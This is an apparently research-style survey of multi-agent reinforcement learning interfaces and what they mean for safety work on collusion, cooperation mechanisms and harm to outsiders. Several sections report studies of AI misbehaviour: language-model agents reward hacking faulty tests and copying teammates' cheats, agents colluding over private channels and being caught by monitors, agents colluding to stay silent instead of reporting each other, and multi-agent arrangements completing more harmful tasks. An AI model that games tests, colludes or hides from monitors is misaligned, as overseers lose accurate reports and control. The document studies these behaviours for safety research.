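None of the rewards so far includes payoffs to anyone outside the group. Suppose the common pot in the public goods game pays for a factory, and every contributed unit costs a village downstream 0.8. If all four agents contribute everything, together they gain 24 and the village loses 32. This looks like the best possible outcome whether a researcher records the shared total or the individual payoffs. It is also collusion in the sense used here, since the agents' cooperation harms others. Free-riders would not have harmed the village, so a researcher who found a way to make the agents cooperate would have increased the harm.

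Research on safe reinforcement learning deals with this by having the environment return a cost c separately from the reward r. The agents then have to

maximise the expected total of r, while keeping the expected total of c at or below a limit d

With a limit of 16, the four agents could contribute at most 20 units in total. A common way to train agents under such a limit is to use r − λc as the reward and raise λ while the cost exceeds the limit. If the agents share the total payoff, each contributed unit is worth 0.6 − 0.8λ, so they stop contributing once λ passes 0.75. This is a weighted sum like the philosophers' reward, but training adjusts the weight to meet a stated limit, and the log still records reward and cost separately, so a researcher can see that the agents earned more by harming the village. The designer still has to think of the village beforehand, as with the buyers harmed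 by colluding sellers.

MOMAland extends PettingZoo's AEC interface by giving each agent a list of rewards, one for each objective, so the village's loss could be one entry and the agent's own payoff another. But most learning algorithms need a single number, and MOMAland includes a wrapper that converts each agent's list into a weighted sum. The weights can differ between agents, so the village's loss can count more in one agent's reward than in another's. A researcher who logs only the weighted sums loses the separate entries.

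With several agents, costs raise the same attribution problem as rewards. If two robots collide, the environment can assign a cost to both, but those costs don't show which robot drove into the other. A sequential interface could attach the cost to the move that triggered it. But MASA-Safe-RL, a library for safe reinforcement learning, currently supports only PettingZoo's parallel environments, according to its documentation page, *Multi Agent*. In those environments, every agent has moved by the time the results arrive, so a researcher who wants to know which agent caused the harm has to add that record to the environment.

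## Agent slots: who can take part

The environment returns observations and rewards as dictionaries with one entry per agent, so it first needs a list of agents. Each name on the list is a slot that a policy must fill. The interface determines which names can appear, and the training software assigns a policy to each.

### Agents that enter, leave or die

PettingZoo keeps two lists of agent names. `agents` holds the names currently in the game, and the environment can add or remove names during play. `possible_agents` holds every name that could ever appear. This list stays fixed even across resets, as do the observation and action formats for each name. In a study of a program that can copy itself, a copy can join halfway through an episode, but only under a name the designer has reserved in advance. The designer therefore has to limit the number of copies before the study begins, which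 matters a good deal when studying whether they multiply out of control.

RLlib has the same two lists. The environment's code decides which agents start, which enter later and which leave early. According to Ray, one agent's action can remove another that hasn't acted at all. For example, a car could force another off the road.

Some training software handles departures less flexibly. PyTorch's *PettingZooWrapper*, a documentation page for the TorchRL library, describes an optional mask that marks dead agents so the learning code can ignore them. By default, the wrapper also resets a parallel environment as soon as one agent is done, though users can change this with the `done_on_any` setting. If a team loses a member at step 10 under the default, the episode ends there, and a researcher would not find out whether the survivors cover for the missing agent or fight over what it left behind.

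### One network for many agents

In RLlib, the user writes a mapping function that takes an agent's name and returns a policy. Each agent has exactly one policy, but a policy can control several agents. Here is a mapping for three workers and a monitor that checks their work:

```
def policy_for(agent):
    if agent == "monitor":
        return "monitor_policy"
    return "worker_policy"
```

The three workers use the same neural network, which is called parameter sharing. This makes training much more efficient. If ten agents each had their own network with 50,000 parameters, there would be 500,000 parameters to train, and each network would learn only from its own agent's experience. A shared network has 50,000 parameters and learns from all ten agents at every step.

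Agents that share a network respond in the same way to the same observation, so they can't learn different roles. The usual remedy, agent indication, labels each observation with the agent's identity. The network can then learn, for example, that agent 3 should stand guard while the others work. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) prove that agents sharing a network in this way can still learn optimal policies.

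A standard network also has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so agents can share one directly only if their observations and actions have the same format. If the formats differ, the programmer can use a wrapper to pad the smaller one to match the larger. For example, if one agent observes four numbers and another observes three, the wrapper adds a zero to the shorter list.

Padding actions is riskier. Suppose the workers have five actions and the monitor has two, "allow" and "block". After padding, the monitor's network has five outputs, three of which mean nothing. If the wrapper treats those three as "allow", an untrained monitor that picks at random will allow 80% of the time instead of 50%. Training may correct this, but the monitor starts out allowing more only because the workers have more actions than it does. Padding with zeros also can't give a shared action format to one agent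 that chooses between two buttons and another that chooses any number between 0 and 1. Ray's own example of an environment with two different agents includes both kinds.

Many safety questions involve agents with different powers, such as a monitor and the agents it monitors, or a buyer and a seller. When an interface gives every agent the same format, these setups are harder to build than a group of interchangeable workers.

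### RLlib's PettingZoo wrapper

PettingZoo allows agents to have different observation and action formats, but for years the RLlib wrapper that converts its environments did not. An early version of the wrapper listed four restrictions: agents had to step in a fixed order, act simultaneously (which ruled out chess), have the same formats, and play positive-sum games. Ray's code change *Updated pettingzoo env to acomidate api changes and fixes* removed the fixed-order and simultaneous-action restrictions.

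The code enforced the rule about formats by comparing every other agent's formats with the first agent's and stopping with an error if any differed. Ray's error message recommended padding. The wrapper in Tianshou, another training library, also used the first agent's observation format for all agents.

In the Ray forum thread *PettingZoo Asymmetric Environments*, a user ran into the rule with `simple_push`, a game in which one agent tries to push another away from a target. The user copied the wrapper, deleted the checks, gave each agent its own policy, and reported that training seemed to work, so the restriction seems to have come from the wrapper rather than from RLlib's learning code. The user found this a minor annoyance, but someone less willing to edit library code might have padded the formats or picked another game.

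The error still appeared in Ray 2.4.0, according to another thread, *Multi Agent PettingZoo*. According to a later version of the wrapper, Ray's *pettingzoo_env.py*, the restriction "has been lifted", and the code stores separate formats for each agent. PettingZoo's documentation still lists different formats as a difference from RLlib, so a reader could plan around a limit that no longer exists.

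Users who want a shared policy still face part of the problem. In a May 2024 thread, *Can't run ParallelPettingZooEnv with agents that has different observation spaces*, a user described a simulation of traffic lights. It worked on four road networks where all the agents had the same format. On a fifth, where formats differed, the user could not assign the agents to one policy in RLlib and marked the problem as blocking the task. Another user correctly replied that such agents need separate policies, which means giving up the savings from sharing.

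The comment about positive-sum games has outlasted the other three restrictions. According to it, agents "are expected to cooperate to maximize reward", but this "isn't a hard restriction", because the concern is only that standard algorithms may do badly in highly competitive games. The code doesn't check the rewards. The comment also conflates positive-sum games with games where agents have an incentive to cooperate. In the public goods game, everyone can gain from cooperation, but each player still does better by free-riding. A newcomer who took the comment literally might avoid mixed-motive games, though there is no evidence that anyone has.

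### High scores with copies, low scores with strangers

Agents that train together can settle on conventions that nobody else follows, as the cooks in OvercookedV2 did when they invented codes. Suppose pairs of agents learn to pass each other on a road, scoring 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Four separate training runs produce two pairs that keep left and two that keep right. Every pair scores 1 in self-play, so none of the four training logs would show a problem. But each pair is compatible with only one of the other three, so the average cross-play score is ⅓.

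Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formula for a game with two players. If training runs 1 and 2 each produce a pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, their cross-play score is

XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²)]

where the superscript shows which player's slot a policy fills and J is the expected total reward. Averaging the two arrangements matters when the players have different roles.

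The gap is also large in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players group face-down cards by colour without talking. In one version, Chirra and colleagues report that agents trained with IPPO scored 7.5 in self-play but 1.6 with partners from other training runs. Policies that GPT-6 Astra wrote as code also scored 7.5 in self-play, but 7.3 with partners from other runs. A researcher who looked only at self-play would have rated the two methods equal.

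*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that partners from separate runs of the same algorithm may have implicit knowledge of each other because they share an architecture. It adds a test with 40 partners from four other kinds of self-play training. Wolski and colleagues examined a narrower concern, that separate teams would program the same algorithm differently. They trained 22 variants of Other-Play, a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions, and kept the 11 that played Yokai competently. The average score was 4.89 between runs of the same variant and 4.85 between different variants. Small programming differences therefore seem to matter little, at least for this algorithm and game. However, all the variants came from one research team, and all the agents had the same goal.

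### Melting Pot's unfamiliar background agents

Strangers may also have conflicting interests. Melting Pot, a test suite that Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021, covers this case by separating the agents that fill the slots in training from those that fill them in the test:

1. The researcher picks an environment with a fixed number of slots and a separate reward for each.
2. The agents under test train in that environment, by any method, without meeting the background agents.
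3. The researcher freezes their policies, so they no longer learn from rewards.
4. The trained agents fill some of the slots. Background agents, which the suite's designers prepared beforehand, fill the rest.
5. The score is the average reward of the agents under test. The researcher then repeats the test with other background agents.

The public goods game shows what this adds. The table gives the payoff to each tested agent for two simple policies.

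| Policy under test | Four copies | Three copies, one background free-rider | One copy, three background free-riders | One copy, three background contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always contribute 10 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Never contribute | 10 | 10 | 10 | 22 |

In self-play, where each agent plays only with copies of itself, the contributor scores 16 and the free-rider scores 10. The contributor still comes out ahead when its copies outnumber a free-rider, but it scores only 4 when it is the only contributor among free-riders. A test that used only self-play would miss this weakness.

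The last column shows that a policy can score well by exploiting the background agents, because the score includes only the tested agents. The free-rider earns 22 this way, while each background agent gets 12 instead of 16. A safety researcher would need to record the background agents' rewards too.

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that an agent among strangers should cooperate with those who reciprocate and resist those who try to exploit it. They say a core challenge is exposing agents to enough different behaviour in training. Testing has the same difficulty, because the results depend on which background agents the designers thought to include.

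Standard interfaces allow such a test. In RLlib, the mapping function could assign some slots to the tested policy and others to frozen policies. But the researcher has to find or train the frozen policies first, which takes much more work than filling every slot with copies of the tested policy.

### Learned policies, language models and people

Filling the slots with different kinds of decision-maker is harder because a learned policy typically receives an array of numbers and returns an action number, a language model reads and writes text, and a person needs a screen and controls. In *MOSAIC*, Mousa, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 23 systems and found none that could run learned policies, language models, vision-language models and people side by side in the same environment with shared random seeds. Shared seeds give each kind of player the same starting conditions, which makes comparisons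 fairer.

Their own platform, MOSAIC, runs each decision-maker as a separate program and translates between it and its slot. In one example, a two-against-two football match, GPT-4o and a policy trained with MAPPO play against another MAPPO policy and a player that acts at random. The paper shows how to configure the match but doesn't report how the teams played.

The survey is part of the case for MOSAIC, and its criteria match what MOSAIC was built to do. Its text counts thirteen benchmarks for language models, but its table lists twelve, which brings the total to 23 with the eleven reinforcement learning frameworks. The text also describes these benchmarks as covering only language agents, but the table lists one as supporting human players and another as supporting learned policies. These errors don't affect the main finding, but it covers only what existing tools support. Researchers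 have still paired people with learned policies in individual experiments, including in Overcooked.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some problems arise only when agents can see how others' work turned out. Agents can learn from one another's successes only if the designer includes those results in their observations.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this with language-model agents solving programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report a task they could not complete. A shared file showed each agent the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions the file also labelled each submission accepted or rejected, and an automatic check accepted anything that passed the visible tests,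 including cheats.

In teams of 4 and 16, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But 30 of 68 agents working alone also cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when their record was empty and the instructions left that sentence out.

Vaid also planted varying numbers of cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. In a separate experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat lowered the rate from 96% to 68%. The visible outcome mattered, but so did the cheat's code, which showed agents how to pass a test that every honest attempt had failed. Agents that saw six honest teammates fail, with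 no cheat to copy, also cheated 14% of the time. When the record was empty, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of the 159 in teams of 256 did.

The experiments with planted records needed only one live agent and a file. Testing whether cheating spreads between agents takes many live agents over several rounds. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 always submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

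Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records, because Vaid assigned only the first, planted cheater at random, and agents may cheat more on some problems regardless of their neighbours. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Every live agent in the networks was a copy of GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results show how cheating spreads among agents with the same weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5, tested separately where it could see an accepted cheat, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Mixing the two models might have slowed the spread, but Vaid did not test a mixed network.

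Vaid wrote a custom program to run the agents instead of using a standard multi-agent interface. The study took its problems from the ImpossibleBench benchmark and called the commercial models through OpenAI's and Anthropic's own interfaces. Two open models ran on vLLM, a program for serving language models. The paper names no multi-agent environment library and gives no reason for building custom software, so it's unclear whether existing libraries were unsuitable or just unnecessary.

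## Messages, promises and payments between agents

Vaid's agents influenced one another through a shared file, which they had only because Vaid built it into the experiment. Warnings, promises and payments also need a place in the interface. If the action format of a bargaining game contains only "accept" and "reject", training cannot produce an explicit threat. Agents can sometimes use ordinary actions as signals, as the cooks in OvercookedV2 did with ingredients, but they first have to invent a code.

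### Three places to put a message

Suppose each agent in a grid game has five moves, and the designer wants to add a vocabulary of eight words.

The designer can make the word part of the action. Suppose an agent has five moves and eight words. If it can either move or speak, it has 13 actions and can't move on a turn when it speaks. If every action pairs a move with a word, it can do both at once, but the policy has 40 actions to learn about. Both versions work with an ordinary `step` call. Other agents receive the word in their next observation, too late to affect what they do in the current step. The log contains only an action number, which the researcher has to decode.

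A separate field keeps moves and messages apart:

```
obs, rewards, done = env.step(actions, messages)
```

When an interface passes messages as a separate argument from moves, the log has a column for them, and the designer can charge for messages or limit their length without changing the moves. Messages arrive with the same delay as if they were sent as moves, unless the environment delivers them early. Standard learning code doesn't handle the extra argument, so someone has to write a wrapper.

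The designer can also hold a round of messages before anyone acts:

```
repeat for each message round:
    for each agent:
        board.add(speak(agent, obs[agent], board))
actions = {agent: act(agent, obs[agent], board) for each agent}
obs, rewards, done = env.step(actions)
```

Agents can now respond to a plan before carrying it out, and the board also serves as a transcript. With six agents and three message rounds, each step takes 24 decisions instead of 6. Talking before acting can justify the extra decisions. In DPBench, messages that arrived a step late did not reduce deadlock, but three rounds of discussion before each action eliminated it for Gemini.

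### Who can message whom

Designers also choose which agents a channel connects. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 arrangements of language-model agents on harmful requests, varying the agents' roles, communication links and memory. In a star, a central orchestrator hands out work and the other agents communicate only with it. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, agents message each other directly. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed, alone or as a group with four specialised roles.

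| Arrangement | Browser tasks | Coding tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

No arrangement was safest everywhere. The desktop differences are small in absolute terms, since 4.5% and 15.9% of 44 tasks are two and seven tasks. Roles also mattered in the browser, where a star with a single executor completed 5% of the harmful tasks and a star with two specialists completed 38%, 3.8 times the rate for an agent working alone. The two-specialist star also did slightly better than the lone agent on harmless tasks, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the problem.

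Hagag and colleagues attribute the star's browser result to divided information. A specialist in the star receives a small instruction, such as filling in one field, that looks harmless by itself, while every agent in the mesh sees the whole request and can refuse it. The arrangements differ both in what agents observe and in who can message whom. Giving the star's specialists the full request would separate the effects of these two differences. More shared memory consistently reduced harm in only one of six combinations of task and arrangement.

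The underlying model also mattered. In every role arrangement, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding tasks. The study measures obedience to a malicious user, not conflict or collusion between agents, but it shows that rearranging roles and channels can change measured risk even when the model stays the same.

### A promise that changes the payoffs

A channel lets agents make promises but does not make them keep any. In this prisoner's dilemma, A's payoff comes first:

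| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If A first sends the message "I will cooperate", the payoffs don't change, so A still has the same reason to defect. For this reason, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes non-binding talk from its list of cooperation mechanisms.

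Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, add a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5. They use the same game with 3 subtracted from every payoff. With the contract in force, the table becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the payments cancel. Cooperating is now better against both a cooperator (2 rather than 1.5) and a defector (1.5 rather than 1), so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. For any payment t, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − t and cooperating with a defector earns t, so the same result holds whenever t is above 1. Both players have reason to sign the contract because each expects 2 with it and 1 without it.

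To support such contracts, the environment has to do four things that an ordinary `step` call does not:

1. It lets one agent propose a contract θ, a rule for transferring reward.
2. It lets the agents accept or reject the proposal, and drops it unless they all accept.
3. It stores the accepted contract as part of the state.
4. At each step it pays R(s, a) + θ(s, a), the game's own rewards plus the transfers, which sum to zero across the agents.

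A wrapper can add messages, promises and payments to an environment. Christoffersen and colleagues trained their agents with RLlib, but not all training software is suitable, because it must keep the agents' rewards separate. The payments sum to zero across agents, so if a program adds the rewards together, as EPyMARL does by default, the payments cancel out and contracts have no effect on the reward used for training.

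In experiments by Christoffersen and colleagues, contracts produced the highest possible total reward in the prisoner's dilemma with two, four and eight agents, while agents trained separately got stuck at a worse equilibrium. In Cleanup, the contract paid agents for each piece of waste they removed. Ordinary training struggled with four and eight agents, so the researchers built a method that first trains agents under randomly chosen contracts. This method matched or beat a single controller running all the agents. This kind of contract relies on the environment to identify who did the cleaning. In the version of Cleanup with the race condition, an agent could gain or lose its payment because of its agent number.

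They also prove that, in a fully observed game with a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy at any point in the game. The proof assumes that only one agent proposes contracts and that this agent can keep the entire gain. The guarantee fails with several proposers.

The larger limitation for safety research is that agents cannot break these contracts. The environment transfers the reward automatically, so researchers can study which agreements agents make but not whether they would honour them.

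A contract could instead require particular actions, but *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) notes that such contracts can be harder to specify and enforce. The environment would have to overrule an agent that submitted a forbidden action, and for Cleanup someone would have to program what "clean the river" means.

### Gifts and mediators

Gifts are easier to add than contracts, since they need only an extra action and a transfer between two rewards, but they are weaker. Suppose A promises B 1.5 for cooperating. Once B has cooperated, A does better to keep the 1.5, and B can foresee this. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proves that in one-shot games a gift always leaves the giver worse off, so adding gifts does not change equilibrium behaviour. Gifts can still affect learning. In Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already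 an equilibrium, they made learning agents more likely to reach it.

A mediator acts for any agent that delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A earns 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on its own, so delegating is A's best choice. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches to delegating alone gains nothing.

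The environment has to collect the decisions to delegate, then choose the mediator's actions and use them in place of the delegating agents' own. An ordinary `step` call instead carries out whatever each agent submits. The substitution makes the commitment credible because, as *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, an agent cannot pretend to commit and then deviate.

Delegating can be risky when punishing another player also hurts the punisher, because the mediator may use the delegating agent to punish. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a gentler rule for two players. The game stays the same unless both delegate, in which case the mediator replaces the outcome with one that leaves neither worse off. In simulations, far more agents delegated to this mediator than to one that punishes.

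### Programs that read each other

In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each in the game above. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

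CliqueBot defects even against a copy of itself that differs only in the name of one variable. DupocBot instead searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other's. The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

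The environment has to guarantee that the code each player reads is the code that will run. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which studies programs that read each other's code, assumes full visibility into the other side's "true operating procedures". The environment also has to guarantee that every program finishes. If A decides by simulating B, and B decides by simulating A, neither ever acts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that skip the simulation with a small probability ε, so the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average. With three players, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, so for small ε the number of runs grows instead.

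An ordinary `step` call receives an action but not the policy that chose it, so it can provide neither guarantee. Researchers usually solve this by having agents submit programs as their actions. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write Python programs for repeated games and revise them after reading the opponent's previous version. Researchers can inspect and test the submitted code, so they can learn more about a strategy than they could from a list of past moves.

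### Which mechanisms sustained cooperation

CoopEval compares several of these devices on the same models. Tewolde and colleagues used four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma above, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers have an incentive to undercut each other. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was told to maximise its own points, and the models played in every possible combination.

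Besides contracts and mediators, they tested repetition, where the same players meet again, and reputation, where partners change but each player sees the others' records. Each model proposed a contract or mediator, the models voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models become more common.

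| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | not applicable |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not applicable |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The underlying games and the models were the same in every row, so this is strong evidence that an interface can change results. The order of the top three is less certain, because the margin of error on repetition is 0.14. The contract average also combines very different scores, because large payments passed between models. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, which is above the payoff for full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56.

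Theory does not predict these gaps, since Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. Contracts and mediators probably succeed partly because a single good proposal is enough for the whole group. But they were also the only mechanisms with a proposal and a vote, which may help players coordinate even if nothing enforces the result. Having the models vote on a non-binding plan would show how much of the gain comes from enforcement.

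The study is also relevant to which questions researchers ask. Tewolde and colleagues say that earlier experiments each tested a single mechanism, and that agents trained by reinforcement learning have to be built for a specific one. A language model can read the rules of a new mechanism as text, which makes it much easier to compare mechanisms.

### Measuring collusion in a team

Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could help agents collude. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, study collusion inside teams of language models that have a common task, such as scheduling hospital patients or dividing up software work. Let F be the team's objective, x* the best outcome for the team, and x the outcome when some of its members form a coalition. The coalition is Δ-collusive if

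F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ

In practice, they replace x* with what the team achieves under normal conditions. The definition depends on outcomes, not intentions, so an incompetent coalition could also meet it.

Agents exchange several rounds of messages on a logged board and then act. Nakamura and colleagues measure the actions and the messages separately. For actions, they calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. Coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the coalition members' average. If the members average 1 and the other agents average 3, the advantage is 2. This calculation needs a reward for each agent and a way to score choices nobody made, so SMAC's single team reward would not be enough. GPT-5.4 rates the evidence of collusion in the messages from 0 to 5.

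In the main experiment, giving two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude raised the message score by an average of 0.51 across 19 models (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no detectable change in who benefited. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. It rose in 15 when the prompt included an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward.

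Nakamura and colleagues call the first result "unprompted collusion", mainly in communication, which may be too strong. In one of their examples, an agent claims a task, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates, which a helpful teammate would also do. The private channel also gave the pair an extra opportunity to talk, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that opportunity from the effect of secrecy. A second public channel would be a better control. There is some evidence of an effect on actions in GPT-4.1-mini, whose coalition advantage rose by 2.18 across 50 runs (interval 0.07 to 4.30), but the researchers chose that model for the larger test because it had already shown a high advantage.

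Monitoring worked well against agents instructed to collude. When a monitor running the same model as the agents read their private channel and reported suspicious messages on the public board, average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. Researchers can test this only if the interface lets a monitor read messages that the other agents cannot.

### Collusion without an outsider

In Colosseum, a coalition can harm its teammates and the team's objective, and the environment records both harms. The prisoner's dilemma has no third party, yet Duclaux and colleagues use it to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to report on each other. Mutual cooperation in this case means that both agents stay silent. They vary how much each program can learn about its opponent, from nothing to its exact code. More transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain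 and the cooperation that emerged under simulated selection.

This is useful evidence about what makes collusion possible, but collusion looks the same in the game as the cooperation that CoopEval is meant to encourage. A researcher can study how agents come to collude without including an outsider, but has to record the outsider's loss to measure the harm.

Researchers can study whether an outsider could prevent collusion only if the interface also gives the outsider observations and actions. In Christoffersen and colleagues' system, any agent can reject a contract. Suppose a third party loses 3 whenever both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate. If the interface included the third party as an agent, the two players would need its consent to sign a contract to cooperate. They could not pay it enough to agree, because they would gain 2 in total from the contract and the third party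 would lose 3.

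## Interfaces for language-model agents

The contract and collusion experiments used language models, which read a description of the game and write a reply. An environment for such an agent has to turn its state into text and the agent's text into an action. The reply is often a tool call, a structured request to run a command, search a database or click on a web page. The environment runs the tool and returns the output as the next observation. Because the environment may contain a computer with files and a browser, it often runs as a separate service that the training program reaches over a network.

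A language-model agent can make dozens of model calls in one episode. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* distinguishes plain tools, where each call is independent of the last, from environments, which keep their state between turns so that an agent's actions affect what it observes later. A harness usually sits between the model and the environment. Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub* defines a harness as the program the model runs in, such as Claude Code or Codex. A harness can act as a wrapper by changing what the model reads and what happens to its replies.

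With language models, it is no longer obvious what counts as one action. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, describe three options:

- **Each token is an action.** An episode then has thousands of actions, and it is hard to say what reward each one deserves.
- **Each reply is an action.** This is closest to the usual loop, with one reward per turn.
- **The whole interaction is an action.** This suits GRPO, a popular training method that compares several attempts at the same task, but the attempt gets only one reward at the end.

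Whether each reply or the whole interaction counts as one action affects what agents learn. In one of GEM's games, the agent guesses a number between 1 and 50 and is told after each guess whether to go higher or lower. Liu and colleagues treated each reply as an action and discounted later rewards by a factor γ per turn. With γ = 0.9, the agent learned binary search, which needs about log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 guesses. With γ = 0.999, it had little incentive to finish early, and in one example it used all ten turns without finding the number. Treating the whole interaction as one action fixes γ at 1, which removes that incentive. In a game with several agents, it would also assign a single reward to a sequence that includes both a betrayal on turn 3 and the retaliation on turn 4.

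### OpenEnv

Meta and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv in October 2025 as a shared format for environments of this kind, as Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) describes. Each environment runs in its own container, an isolated package with all the software it needs. Agents use the same `reset` and `step` loop as in Gym, and `step` returns an observation, a reward and a `done` flag. A third call, `state`, returns information about the episode, such as its identifier and step count, according to the copy of the project's README in the Ecosyste.ms catalogue (*OpenEnv*). Unlike PettingZoo's `state`, it gives a view of the whole world only if the environment's designer adds one.

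In the README for Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, the maintainers thank the Farama Foundation and describe their interface as "heavily inspired" by Gymnasium. OpenEnv adopted Gymnasium's call names and its assumption of a single agent.

In June 2026, a committee of nine organisations, including Meta's PyTorch team, Nvidia, Prime Intellect and Hugging Face, took over OpenEnv. At the same time, Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) announced that OpenEnv would standardise how people publish and run environments, and leave other libraries to define rewards. This makes it easier to keep an environment fixed and vary the reward, as Coopetition-Gym does. It also makes scores harder to compare, because two groups can train in the same environment on different rewards. SMAC has a default reward meant to prevent this. A separate library could calculate a reward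 for each agent, but the result of `step` can still hold only one reward.

The committee has since grown to eleven members, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation, which still describes the software as experimental. Microsoft, one of the new members, predicts in *The durable asset is the loop you own. OpenEnv is its protocol* that OpenEnv can do for training what the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, did for tool use. If that happens, many more people will start from OpenEnv's single-agent loop.

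Multi-agent support in OpenEnv is not necessarily ruled out. Hugging Face and Microsoft name nine proposals for extending OpenEnv, on subjects such as tool discovery, delayed rewards, harnesses and collections of tasks. None of the titles mentions multiple agents, though a proposal may cover more than its title suggests. Hugging Face's *OpenSpiel Environment*, the documentation for an integration that brings OpenSpiel's games into OpenEnv, provides more direct evidence. Its list of limitations includes "Single agent only (no self-play yet)", and the "yet" suggests that this could change.

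### A poker opponent that never learns

The OpenEnv integration includes six of OpenSpiel's more than 70 games. Four are single-player. The other two, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker (a simple form of poker), come with a built-in opponent that picks a legal action at random by default. The user can instead make it always pick the first or last legal action. Gym's Go environment also had a built-in opponent in 2016, but that opponent was Pachi, a program built to play Go.

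Kuhn poker shows what a learner misses. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives a card, and can pass or bet another chip. If one player bets, the other must match the bet or give up the pot. Suppose the learner moves first, as it does by default. The random bot matches half of all bets whatever its card, so the learner can expect these results, in chips:

| Learner's card | Bet | Pass, then play as well as possible |
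|---|---|---|
| Jack | −0.5 | −1 |
| Queen | +0.5 | 0 |
| King | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Against the random bot, betting is never worse than passing, so no strategy beats betting every hand, which earns an average of half a chip. But a rival that could learn would soon start folding with a jack and calling with a queen or king. Betting every hand would then lose an average of a third of a chip. A careful first player can limit its average loss to 1/18 of a chip against any opponent, but training against the random bot doesn't reward that caution.

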